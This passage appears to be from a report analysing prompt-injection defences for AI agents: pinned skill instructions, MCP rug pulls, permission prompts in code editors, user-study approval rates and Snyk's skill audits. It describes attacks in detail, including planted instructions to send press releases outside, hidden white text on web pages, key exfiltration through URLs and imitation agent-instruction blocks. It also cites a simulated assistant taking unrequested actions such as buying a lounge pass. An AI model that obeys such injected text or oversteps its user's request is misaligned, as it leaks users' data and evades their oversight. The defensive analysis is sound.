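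Asking for approval on every run would be too disruptive, and a hash makes it unnecessary. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same one. The software stores the approved text's fingerprint and compares it with that of each new download. Here is how that could work for house-style, with invented fingerprints.

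| Day | Style guide on the server | Fingerprint | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Original guide, 40 lines | 7c1e… | Shows the address and all 40 lines; the user approves |
| Tuesday | No change | 7c1e… | Passes the guide to the model without asking |
| Wednesday | Line 12 now asks for single quotation marks | b204… | Holds the guide back and shows the old and new line 12; the user approves |
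| Friday | New line 41: send every press release to an outside address for proofreading | e95d… | Holds the guide back and shows line 41; the user refuses, and the model gets Wednesday's copy |

The software has to store the approved text as well as its fingerprint so that it can show what changed and fall back on the approved version. It must also give the model the same download it checked. If the agent fetched a second copy, the server could send harmless text for the check and malicious text to the agent. The software should ask the user again when the address changes, or when the approved text tells the model to load further instructions from elsewhere, because those instructions would have their own fingerprint.

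For Moltbook, the same method would replace the version check. The agent could run six times a day without asking the user for approval as long as the heartbeat file stayed the same. If the operator put the date or a daily announcement in that file, the user would get a request every day and would soon approve them out of habit. Operators would therefore have a reason to keep stable instructions in one file and news in another. The heartbeat also runs when the user is away. If the file changes then, the software should keep using the old copy until the user responds, even though some commands may fail if Moltbook has changed its service.

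A fingerprint can show that a text has changed, but the user still has to judge the change. Line 41 is easy to spot in the example because it is one plain sentence. In a rewrite of 300 lines, the same sentence would be much harder to find, and it might look reasonable even to a user who found it. When Schmotz and colleagues planted instructions for a theft in a PowerPoint skill, they disguised the theft as a backup, which many people would approve. The sale of Moltbook would not have triggered a request for approval, because a change of owner does not change the text.

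A ban burdens developers who have an honest reason to load instructions, while consent requires users to read what they approve. For a public directory with many users who aren't programmers, a ban seems the better default, because most of them would approve almost anything. Consent with a stored fingerprint makes more sense inside a company, where one person who knows the style guide can approve each change for everybody.

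Snyk's scanner already includes a simple form of this comparison. Invariant Labs defines W003, "Entity has changed", as a warning that a tool's description is different from before. The change could be a rug pull, in which somebody replaces a harmless tool with a malicious one after users have come to trust it. Unlike renewed consent, the warning appears when the user runs the scanner, by which time the agent may already have read the new description. Its definition also covers only tool descriptions, so a changed heartbeat file would not trigger it.

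W003 should almost always be right that a description has changed, but treating the warning as proof of malice would usually be wrong. Developers often reword descriptions for ordinary reasons, which is a reason to show the user the old and new wording along with the warning. The blog post *MCP Tool Poisoning* recommends a stricter version, in which the client compares fingerprints whenever it loads a tool and refuses any changed description until somebody reviews it. Most clients don't do this, according to *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (2026), another developer's blog post. They load the descriptions once and don't ask again if the server later delivers different ones.

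### What the protocol and other directories require

The Model Context Protocol leaves most of this to agent developers. Its November 2025 specification says there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call, and that applications "SHOULD" show confirmation prompts (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation that developers may depart from if they have a good reason. These recommendations cover tool calls and don't mention approving the text that the tools return.

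An MCP server can notify a client that its list of tools has changed. In a March 2025 diagram from Model Context Protocol (2025), the client then fetches the new list, with no step that shows it to the user. The specification advises treating tool descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But it also acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, as the blog post *Tool Metadata Poisoning* points out.

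The July 2026 revision may make changes easier to detect. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's list of tools no longer varies from one connection to the next. So if a client sees a different list from yesterday's, the server has probably changed it. A malicious server could still break this rule.

OpenAI's directory for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex comes closer to pinning. The original rule, quoted in the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, was that tool names and descriptions were "locked for safety" once an app was public, and any change required a new review. In the thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer called jbrodriguez reported changing one tool description and finding that ChatGPT kept using the old one even after reinstalling. OpenAI's support staff replied that this was expected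 because ChatGPT was using the reviewed snapshot.

OpenAI has since made the process faster. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company now scans each published MCP server daily and lets a changed description go live if it passes automated checks. If a change fails, ChatGPT keeps using the previously approved description, and a new tool stays unavailable until it is approved. The rules for skills are stricter. A developer who changes one has to upload a new package and repeat the checks and review. In effect, the directory stores the approved text for all its users, so they don't have to compare versions themselves.

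This protects tools' descriptions but not the results they return. According to a reply in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, OpenAI locks the list of tools at submission, but calls still go to the developer's live server. The tool that "returns the current style guide" could therefore keep its approved description while returning something different every day.

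OpenAI's rules for an earlier generation of ChatGPT plugins barred instructions meant to steer the model's behaviour, including in a plugin's responses. In *Plug-in Policies (irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions)*, a developer objected that plugins hardly work without some guidance for the model and asked what the rule meant. The complaint is fair, because even a response such as "no flights found, try another date" steers the model.

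ClawHub, the marketplace that Snyk audited, leaves the decision to the user. Its scanner flagged Moltopia, another agent service whose server can replace its skill's instructions. ClawHub's *Openclaw Skill* recommends enabling automatic updates only if the user trusts Moltopia to supply future instructions, and requiring manual review otherwise. For a republished Moltbook skill, ClawHub's *Molt Skills* recommends pinning the remote files or reviewing them before use. Both recommendations are sensible, but the user would have to follow them without help.

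Some agents check skills when installing them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that nine support skills. One, Hermes, scans skills before installation and can quarantine them. OpenClaw sends installations through an approval process that verifies where a skill comes from. Moltbook's update is an ordinary download command that overwrites a file in a folder the agent already trusts, so the new version probably avoids these checks unless the agent also watches that folder.

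### The case for loading text remotely

Developers have good reasons to want remote text. SAP's *Dynamic Content Injection Design* (2026) describes the problem for CAP, the company's framework for building business applications. SAP releases a new version of CAP every month, so a model's training data is always out of date, and handwritten advice files soon become outdated too. An agent without the release notes may write code that calls a function that no longer exists.

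SAP's solution is to fetch text at set times and keep a copy. Authors put a marker containing a page's address in an advice file. When the user runs a synchronisation command, the program downloads the page, cuts it to a maximum length and stores the result. The agent reads a file containing the stored copy on every turn. If the copy is too old, the program shows the user when it last fetched the text and offers to synchronise.

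This is a kind of consent prompt, but the user agrees to newer text without seeing it. The design has no step for reviewing changes, and SAP has postponed tracking content fingerprints to a later version. The program already stores the old copy, so it could show the differences at that point. The risk is modest for release notes on SAP's own website, and few users would want to read them all. The same mechanism would be much riskier with an address outside SAP's control.

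Speed is another argument for self-updating skills. After a failure like the one at Moltbook, an operator may want every agent to replace its access key the same day. If the instruction has to wait for a review, some keys will stay exposed longer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that skills should be self-contained and that marketplaces should deliver the updates. A marketplace can scan each version, give everybody the same one, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. None of this is possible when the text goes straight from the author's server to the agent. OpenAI's daily scans suggest that the delay needn't be long, at least for tool descriptions. The reply is weaker for a marketplace that checks little. ClawHub had no security review in February 2026, so moving Moltbook's updates there would have created a public record of versions without stopping a bad one. The reply also depends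 on users installing from a marketplace, but Moltbook's instructions send the agent directly to Moltbook's site.

The reply still seems right for instructions in most cases, since few skills need new ones every four hours. Documentation, however, changes often and comes from thousands of sites that no marketplace could package. The usual compromise is to let extensions fetch documentation as data while their instructions stay fixed, which works as long as the documentation contains only data.

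### Documentation that addresses the model

Some documentation now includes instructions for AI agents. Snyk's page listing the security rules in its code scanner ends with a block headed "Agent Instructions". According to the block, an agent can get information missing from the page by sending a request to the same address with a question attached, and the site will reply with an answer and relevant excerpts. The block names GitBook, the company that hosts the documentation, and its general wording suggests that GitBook adds it to its customers' pages. Model Context Protocol's list of changes opens with an instruction to fetch an index file before exploring further.

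Suppose a skill reads Snyk's page to learn whether the scanner checks for a certain mistake in Java. A filter that looks for instructions in fetched text would be right to flag the block, because the block is such an instruction. The flag would be a false positive if it were taken to mean that the block is malicious. Removing the block would also make the answer harder for the user to get if it was on another page.

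Whether Clause F forbids the skill depends on what the skill tells Claude to do with the page. A skill that says "answer from Snyk's documentation" directs Claude to information, and the block of agent instructions is loaded only incidentally. A skill that says "read the page and follow its agent instructions" directs Claude to behavioural instructions, which the clause forbids. A reviewer can tell these skills apart by reading their files, but Claude may treat the page the same way in both cases.

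A ban on everything written as a command would be too broad, because documentation is full of commands, such as "run this to install the package", that a coding agent often has to follow. A more useful test is whether the text helps with the task the user set or adds a new one. Snyk's block mostly passes, because it offers another way to answer the same question. SAP recommends a similar block instructing agents to prefer its command-line tool to web searches for SAP topics. This too may help the user, but it steers the agent away from a competing tool. In an extension submitted to Anthropic's directory, it could conflict with clause E unless the user had asked for it.

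Even a helpful block carries some risk. The model writes the question from whatever is in its context, so a question about a bug in an unreleased product could reveal details of that product to the company running the documentation site. Because the site composes a new answer each time, a stored fingerprint can't be used to verify it. The user could approve the site or each request, but couldn't approve the text in advance.

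An attacker could also copy the format by ending a page on another site with a block in the same friendly style that asks the agent to attach the relevant source file for a more accurate answer. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the source of a text largely by its style, so a model that has learned to follow genuine blocks may be more likely to follow an imitation. Documentation companies could avoid encouraging that habit by offering the question service as an MCP tool. The user would choose to install it, and a directory could review and pin its description. The answers would still be outside text, but the model wouldn't have to follow instructions from a web page to get them.

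## How code editors ask before a model reads a web page

A directory can review an extension's files, but not every page the extension will open after installation. A code editor can ask the user for consent at the time of the download. Its prompt can ask separately whether the agent may contact the address and whether the model may read what came back.

Asking about the address protects data that could leave the user's computer. A web server receives the full address of every page requested from it, including any data in that address. If hidden text leads a model to request a page whose address ends with the user's access key, the attacker can read the key in the server's log, even if the page is empty. Asking about the response protects the model from instructions in the returned text. With the article on bicycle gears, a user who checks the address sees an ordinary cycling site and reasonably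 approves it, so only a check on the returned text could stop the sentence in white type from reaching the model.

An attacker can combine both threats by injecting an instruction on one page for the model to send data out in its next request. Checking addresses can therefore limit the damage even after an injection has worked.

### VS Code's two approvals

In November 2025, VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, began asking users to review responses containing outside data before the agent uses them. Its release notes, *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025), call this "post-approval" and give prompt injection as the reason. Post-approval applied to the built-in fetch tool and to MCP tools that declare "openWorldHint", a label for tools that deal with the outside world. An MCP server's developer sets that label, so if a server returned forum posts without it, users would presumably not have been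 asked to review them.

VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* sets out the procedure for fetched pages. For the bicycle article it would go like this:

1. The agent tries to fetch the page. VS Code shows a dialog with the address, and the user can approve this one request or all future requests to the same address or domain.
2. VS Code downloads the page but keeps its text out of the context.
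3. VS Code asks whether to add the text to the chat. The user can again approve once, or approve all future responses from that address or domain.
4. If the user agrees, the model receives the text.

An approval in step 1 doesn't count for step 3. VS Code also keeps a list of trusted domains, for which it skips the first question but not the second. In the settings, a user can let the agent contact a site freely while still reviewing everything the site returns.

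This procedure belongs to VS Code's Local harness. A harness is the software around a model that assembles its context and carries out its tool calls. VS Code has deprecated the Local harness and will remove it by February 2027, according to VS Code's *Choose an agent harness*. The recommended replacement, the Copilot harness, asks only the first question for its built-in fetch tool. VS Code's security guide says that approving a URL there permits contacting the site, with no separate prompt to review the response before the model uses it. The guide advises readers to treat returned content as data, but a model can't reliably do the same.

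VS Code says it changed harness because the Copilot harness behaves more consistently across GitHub's Copilot products, lets users continue a session on another machine, and keeps working after they close the editor window. VS Code's *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (2026) adds that the old runtime belonged to a single window and stopped when that window closed. VS Code's blog describes the move as "guided by data and user feedback". None of these reasons concerns prompt injection, so the loss of response review may be a side effect. The second prompt would make a background agent wait at every page until its user came back, which could be a reason to drop it, though VS Code kept the first prompt, which can stop the agent in the same way.

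A company that wants response review can keep using the Local harness for now, but according to VS Code, that harness doesn't enforce some of the sandbox and permission rules that administrators can set for Copilot sessions.

Skills can also bring in web text without the fetch tool. For example, VS Code treats the trail-report skill's download script as a terminal command, which follows different rules. According to VS Code, commands in Copilot sessions can run without a prompt inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks they can reach but allows outgoing network access by default. A user who turns on the sandbox for safety may therefore let the script add forum posts to the context without being asked to approve either the address or the text.

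### Controls that check only the address

The code editor Zed added a confirmation to its fetch tool in August 2025. Irwin explains in *Require confirmation for fetch tool* that an injection could trick the agent into leaking private code or access keys in a URL, and that the easiest prevention was to make the user look at the URL first. In the code of that change, the download waits for the user's approval, and the text then goes to the model without a second check. The confirmation therefore doesn't protect against instructions on the page, but it can stop an injected model from leaking data through the fetch tool if the user notices the data in the URL. Encoded data may be hard to notice, since many ordinary URLs contain long strings of meaningless characters.

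Anthropic used a fixed rule instead of a permission prompt when it added web fetching to the Claude API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, quotes the documentation, which limits Claude to fetching URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, in the results of tools that the developer's software runs, or in earlier search and fetch results. Claude can't fetch a URL it has composed itself, so if an injected instruction tells it to add the user's access key to a URL and fetch it, the request fails.

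Willison thinks this blocks the most common method of stealing data, but he points out that many applications paste untrusted text into the user's message, so an attacker's URL can still count as one the user supplied. In principle, a page could also leak some data by offering two links and telling Claude to follow the first if the user's files mention a certain company and the second if they don't. Both links have appeared in the conversation, so Claude could request either one, and the attacker could tell from the request whether the files mention the company.

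The rule doesn't stop injected instructions either. A link on a fetched page counts as a URL from an earlier fetch result, so a short injection could still send Claude to a longer one, as in the attacks that Greshake and colleagues described.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule based on whether a URL was already public. A separate crawler records URLs from the open web without access to anyone's conversations. If the exact URL is in that record, it is unlikely to contain a user's secrets, and the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, the agent looks for a different site, or the user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation. OpenAI says this check does not guarantee that a page is free of harmful instructions. An attacker can publish a page containing them and wait for the crawler to record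 its URL. The bicycle article would probably pass the check, since it is an ordinary public page.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules have a clear advantage over Zed's prompt for the threat they address, because software can check exactly whether a URL has appeared before, while people can get tired of answering prompts. Neither company could write a similar rule for responses, because no exact comparison can determine whether a sentence on a new page will mislead a model.

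### Whether a person can review a fetched page

VS Code's second approval leaves that judgement to the user. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word article takes 20 minutes to read. A user who asked for a five-point summary wanted to avoid reading the article, and a user whose agent compares ten such articles would have more than three hours of reading to do.

The prompt should show the user the extracted text exactly as the model will receive it, which makes hidden text easier to catch. White type on a white background is invisible in a browser, but it looks like any other text once software has extracted it. Opening the page in a browser is also a poor substitute because the site may not send the same page to the model. Willison found that Claude's consumer app identifies itself to websites when it fetches a page, so a malicious site could send Claude a version that no human visitor gets.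 The software would also need to mark characters that take up no space on the screen, since these can hide text even in an extracted copy.

The user still has to recognise the attack. A recommendation to buy from a certain shop looks normal in an article on bicycle gears, and even a programmer who knows GitBook's "Agent Instructions" might not spot an imitation.

With two questions per page, an agent that reads 15 pages from different sites can interrupt its user 30 times. The user can avoid this by approving all future responses from a domain, but then the editor won't ask them to review any page the domain publishes later. The release that introduced post-approval also let users trust all of an MCP server's tools at once. Response review is probably most useful for a short page from an unfamiliar site, or when software first picks out the passages that look like instructions, so the user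 has only a few lines to read.

### What people do with permission prompts

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, an account of a 2025 security test, says VS Code ran some standard tools, such as reading files, automatically because asking users to approve every tool call "would be tedious". But it also calls confirmation for sensitive tools the primary defence against prompt injection, and its findings support that. The tester got the agent to send an access token to an outside server without asking the user. In response, VS Code's developers made the agent ask for confirmation before fetching a URL it had never seen. Another GitHub post, *The harness is all you need (mostly)*, advises readers to turn on "Allow All", because otherwise the agent stops for approval whenever it needs to do some work.

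How well permission prompts protect users depends partly on how carefully people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay attention to some dialogs, although people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

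Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

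Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with that classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own machines. Both points could make people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are in practice. But even if people caught three times as many, most would still get through.

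Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found people more careful, though far from reliable. The experiment had 113 participants from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of asking:

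| How the prompts worked | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt before every action | 34 | 18 | 40% |
| A model chose which actions needed a prompt | 44 | 10 | 46% |
| Participants wrote rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 67% |

Yan's participants who saw every action refused about 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The prompts probably explain part of the gap. Yan described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or money involved, whereas Anthropic's testers had to understand a command. Unrequested actions were also common in Yan's study, and participants had little time to tire over 18 prompts.

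The second row gives little reason to hope that fewer prompts will make people more careful. Seven of the ten prompts in that group were about unrequested actions, and participants still approved nearly half of them. The 67% in the third row is harder to interpret, because participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan added people to that group after the initial random assignment. The simulated assistant took all the unrequested actions on its own, not because of an injected page.

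Programmers' descriptions of their own habits are consistent with this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures may well be worse.

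Nearly all respondents in the survey (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only permissions, and 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. This makes sense for protecting files, but fetching a web page is also a kind of reading, so users may be least careful about the requests that bring in an attacker's text.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files; some reports fall into both groups. A prompt that shows only a URL has the same weakness, since the user can tell little from the address about the text behind it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites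 usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the agent instead of approving its actions in advance. This could keep an injection from doing damage if the user notices in time that the agent has gone off course, but it won't stop the model from reading the page.

No study here tested how well people review fetched pages, which users are asked to do in VS Code's second approval. They would probably do worse than when reviewing commands, because a page is much longer and an injected sentence can look harmless.

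Anthropic has moved this review to software. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans start in auto mode, in which a classifier blocks risky actions and a separate check scans web pages, files and tool results for attempts to hijack the model. If the check finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to Claude's context. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. With auto mode off and every action allowed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so the models themselves seem to have provided most of the resistance. Automatic review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the rate from 19% to 5.8%.

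These rates are much lower than those Ye and colleagues found in OpenAI's 2025 models, which weakens the case for interrupting the user at every page. But Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks tuned against the current models and the scanner might succeed considerably more often.

### Lists of trusted domains

Editors can also show fewer prompts by exempting certain sites. According to GitHub, VS Code's default list of exempt sites in 2025 contained the user's own machine, several Microsoft domains and GitHub's domains. A trusted domain can hold text from millions of strangers, even though Microsoft and GitHub are reasonable companies to trust with a web request. Anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project, and in GitHub's security test the malicious text was in such an issue.

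GitHub wrote that VS Code's developers then separated the fetch tool from this list, which they had made for another purpose. According to VS Code's current documentation, however, request approval in the Local harness uses the list. This is a fairly small problem there, because a page from a trusted domain still needs separate response approval. The Copilot harness has no second approval step for its built-in fetch, so once the user chooses to always allow GitHub's main site, the model can read any issue there without another prompt.

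The Copilot harness limits each saved approval to the exact host shown, so approving a site doesn't cover its subdomains. This helps when different people run different subdomains, but not with GitHub issues or the hiking forum, where everyone posts on the same host.

Domain lists also don't fully prevent data leaks. OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at a trusted domain may end at an attacker's server if the software checks only the first address. A very short list reduces this risk but produces frequent warnings about ordinary sites, which teaches people to click through the warnings. The Claude API lets developers restrict fetching to domains they choose. Willison considers this much stronger protection than the rule about earlier URLs, but he says it is tricky to find domains that nobody can use to extract data.

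A better list for guarding against injected instructions would be based on who can write the text. VS Code's settings accept patterns that cover part of a site. In the Local harness, a user could automatically accept responses from a project's published manual, which only its maintainers can edit, and keep reviewing responses from its issue tracker. The remaining prompts would then be about text that strangers can write. The user would have to know who can edit each part of the site, and an attacker could still take over a maintainer's account.

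## Warnings on search, documentation and security tools at skills.sh

The skills.sh directory warns users before installation by publishing security audits of the skills it lists, whereas code editors prompt users while the agent is working. Many of the warnings are on tools for searching the web, finding documentation or inspecting other people's code. These tools can't work without reading text written by strangers.

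### What a visitor sees

The web-hosting company Vercel runs the skills.sh directory, which combines audit results from three outside services: Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* reports that over 60,000 skills have been audited. If an audit flags a skill as malicious, Vercel hides it from the leaderboard and search results, and anyone who opens its page directly sees a warning before installing it. The command-line installer also displays audit results and risk levels before adding a skill. The list of auditors may have grown since Vercel's announcement, because SkillSafe, a vendor's blog, also names Runlayer and ZeroLeaks as sources of audit results.

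Each Snyk audit has a page headed Pass, Warn or Fail, with a date and an overall risk level. The page then lists the scanner's findings, each with a code, level, score and written reason. Snyk's *fetch* (2026), for example, gives a web fetcher a Warn, a medium risk level, and the code W011 (exposure to outside text) with a score of 1.00. The written reason lists the tools the skill uses to read arbitrary web pages.

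The other auditors use different scales. Socket's *vercel-automation* (2026) gives a medium alert with 85% confidence and 72% severity, mainly because the skill sends sensitive operations through another company's MCP server. Gen Agent Trust Hub puts tags next to its overall rating, and a worrying tag doesn't necessarily lower the rating. Its *code* (2026) shows a Pass and the word SAFE beside the tag for indirect prompt injection.

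Two auditors can therefore notice the same thing and give opposite ratings. On 26 May 2026, Snyk's *audit-skill* (2026) failed a tool for auditing skills, while Gen Agent Trust Hub's *audit-skill* (2026) passed it as safe. Both recorded that the tool reads untrusted material. Snyk's Fail came from a separate finding that the tool's report must quote the exact lines that triggered an alert, and those lines might contain a password. A visitor can understand the disagreement by reading both reasons, but can't tell from the headings alone which rating to trust.

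### Web fetchers and documentation finders

The web fetcher's exposure is real but unavoidable, because its job is to read outside pages. The warning can help someone decide whether to give an agent web access, but not which fetcher to choose, because an accurate scanner would flag all of them.

Small differences in score don't help with that choice either, because a gap of 0.10 is probably just variation in the language-model judge. Snyk's *search* (2026) gives 0.90 to a companion skill that also fetches pages and was audited in the same minute as the fetcher that scored 1.00. Two apparently near-identical copies of another search skill also received different scores, 1.00 in Snyk's *web-search* (2026) of 4 May and 0.90 in Snyk's *web-search* (2026) of 13 May.

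Documentation finders give their authors more choice about sources. Snyk's *docs-guide-knowledge* (2026) describes a skill that looks for a site's llms.txt file (a guide to the site written for language models), documentation files on GitHub, the site's list of pages, and web search results. The skill's W011 score of 0.90 reflects a real exposure. Its author could reduce that exposure by dropping web search, but the skill would then fail more often on poorly documented software.

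The same skill also received W012, Snyk's warning for instructions or code loaded from outside, with a score of 0.90, because the fetched documentation enters the model's context and could therefore control the agent. The same is true of every skill that reads web pages, yet the web fetcher didn't receive W012. If W012 is meant to identify dynamic instruction loading, this looks like a false positive, since the skill uses the documentation it fetches to answer questions.

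W012 fits Snyk's *docs-seeker* (2026) better. That skill downloads llms.txt files from context7.com and uses them to decide which pages its agents read next and what instructions they get, so the operator of context7.com can direct part of the work. This warning helps users choose, because someone who has never heard of context7.com might prefer a finder that goes straight to a project's own site. But both finders have the same two codes with the same scores, so users would have to read the reasons to see the difference.

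### A product list and a self-updating skill

Snyk's *data-capture-sdk* (2026) gives a skill for software from the company Scandit only one warning, W012, with a score of 0.80. The skill downloads lists of products and features from Scandit's GitHub repository and bases its recommendations on them. It does depend on outside text, but only people who can change that repository can change the lists. Scandit could avoid this dependence by including the lists in the skill, but the skill might then recommend a discontinued product until the user updates it.

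This warning does little to help developers decide, because anyone who wants to build an app with Scandit's software already has to trust the company's code. The wording is also too strong. Snyk's reason begins "Potentially malicious external URL detected", which makes a product list sound malicious.

Snyk's *5-5-3-2* (2026) covers a skill that is much closer to what W012 is for. The skill must first run a script that checks GitHub for a new version of its own SKILL.md, and the agent may then reload its instructions. The skill's author could avoid this by leaving updates to the directory, and users have good reason to prefer a skill that can't change this way. Snyk gave the skill 1.00 for both codes, but the page shows the same Warn and medium level as the page for Scandit's product list.

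### Tools that read GitHub

In March 2026, Snyk gave a skill called github a W011 warning with a score of 0.90 because the skill reads issues, review comments and other text that the public can write. Snyk's *fix-false-positive* (2026) gives the same score to a skill that reads issues, edits a set of rules in response, then commits the changes and opens a pull request (a proposal to merge them into the project).

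Both skills are exposed to text by strangers when they work on public projects. They wouldn't be in a private repository where only colleagues can post, but the scanner can't determine which repository the user will choose. The fix-false-positive skill could reduce its exposure by accepting only issues that a maintainer has approved. The second skill changes files based on what it reads, which matters to anyone choosing between them. Snyk mentions this in its written reason, but the score and level don't reflect it.

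Snyk's *gh-code-scanning* (2026) gives a somewhat lower score of 0.70 to a skill that reads alerts from GitHub's code scanner. In explaining the score, Snyk mentions only rule descriptions and sample file paths, where outsiders have less room to write.

The exposure is less clear in Snyk's *github-script* (2026), which gives 0.30 to a skill for building automated GitHub workflows. The finished workflow will process pull-request titles and comments written by outsiders, but that text doesn't necessarily reach the agent that builds the workflow, so the flag may be a false positive for that agent. The workflow could still handle the text unsafely, though that risk needs a different warning.

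### Security tools that read suspicious text

A security scanner has to read files that someone may have written to deceive it. Snyk's *skill-vetter* (2026) covers a skill that has the agent download another skill and read all its files before installation. The W011 warning, scored 0.90, is clearly justified. A malicious skill could include a note saying a security team has already approved it, and the vetting agent might believe the note. The skill's author can't avoid this risk while using a model to judge the text, but could run the vetting in an agent without access to private files.

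The skill also received W012 with a score of 1.00. It meets the warning's condition because it downloads instructions, but the agent is supposed to inspect them rather than follow them. A user who treats W012 as a sign of self-updating would misunderstand what the vetter does.

Snyk's *skill-security* (2026) describes a different method, in which a script searches the suspicious files for patterns and gives the agent a report. The outside text reaches the model through that report. The report could avoid much of this exposure by giving the name of the rule and the line number without quoting the line. That would keep an attacker's sentences away from the model, though users might have to open the file themselves. The warning would be more useful if it distinguished the two methods, but both tools scored 0.90 for W011.

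Snyk appears to flag some security skills just for discussing the danger. Snyk's *indirect-prompt-injection* (2026) gives a W011 score of 1.00 to a skill that teaches an agent to defend itself when reading emails, web pages and shared documents, on the grounds that the skill names these sources. But the agent would presumably read them anyway, so installing the skill adds a defence without necessarily adding any outside text. Snyk's *llm-security* (2026) flags another skill for discussing documents that "your agent retrieves". Both flags are probably false positives for exposure, and a user who avoided the first skill because of W011 would lose some protection.

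Snyk's *npx* (2026) also applies W011 too broadly, giving a score of 0.90 to a skill that downloads and runs software packages. Running a stranger's code is a serious risk, but the stated reason doesn't mention any text from strangers that the model would read, so W012 would fit better.

### What the October scores can show

Snyk's audits of GitHub tools suggest a large change between spring and autumn. In October, Snyk's *audit* (2026) scored a skill that searches GitHub issues at only 0.30. The table compares this score with those of the other GitHub tools, including a skill called github that was covered in another audit.

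| Date in 2026 | Skill | W011 score | Snyk's description of the text |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 30 March | github | 0.90 | Public, user-generated content |
| 30 March | fix-false-positive | 0.90 | Public, user-generated issues |
| 1 May | gh-code-scanning | 0.70 | Content generated by users or repositories |
| 28 May | github | 0.85 | Text written by outsiders |
| 9 October | audit | 0.30 | Free text written by outsiders |
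| 14 October | github-script | 0.30 | Free text submitted by outsiders |

Snyk's wording and scores seem to have changed at different times. Before late May, its usual reason for a warning was that public content could influence what the agent does. Since then, its reasons have mainly been about whether an outsider wrote the text and how it reaches the context. Scores were still high after that change. Snyk's *skill-forge* (2026), dated 13 June, uses the newer wording and gives 0.95, even though the skill sanitises web text before passing it to the model. So the new wording alone doesn't explain the October scores.

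Snyk may have changed how it calculates the score between June and October. The October skills may also carry less risk. The skill called audit runs a search for issues, whereas fix-false-positive acts on what the issues contain, and github-script may not expose its own agent. Two October audits of different skills aren't enough to tell whether either explanation is right. It would be better to scan the same version of one skill with both versions of the scanner. In *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Snyk promises to re-evaluate skills as its detection improves, so it may already have the results.

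Each code has a fixed level, so even a score of 0.30 produces a Warn. A visitor who reads only the heading won't notice if Snyk has made the score more lenient.

### How many warnings a user will see

In Snyk's February audit, W011 appeared on 9% of the top 100 skills at skills.sh and 17.7% of ClawHub skills. If a share *p* of skills carries the warning and flags are independent, the probability of at least one warning among *n* installed skills is

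1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For 20 skills, this gives a probability of 1 − 0.91^20, or 85%, at the skills.sh rate and 1 − 0.823^20, or 98%, at the ClawHub rate. The average user would see 1.8 warnings at the first rate and 3.5 at the second. The probability passes 50% with only eight skills at the skills.sh rate and four at the ClawHub rate.

Warnings probably aren't independent, because people tend to install related tools. Suppose half of users choose mostly formatting skills, 2% of which carry W011, and the other half choose mostly research skills, 16% of which do. The overall rate is still 9%, but the chance of at least one warning among 20 skills is 33% for the first group and 97% for the second. The average is about 65%, compared with 85% if warnings were independent, and the people who need retrieval tools see nearly all the warnings.

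A user who checks these two or three short warnings will nearly always find a legitimate tool, at least among well-known skills, and may stop checking. That is a bigger problem than the time it takes to read them. The calculation leaves out Snyk's other codes and the other auditors, so the total number of warnings will be higher.

### What warnings cost authors

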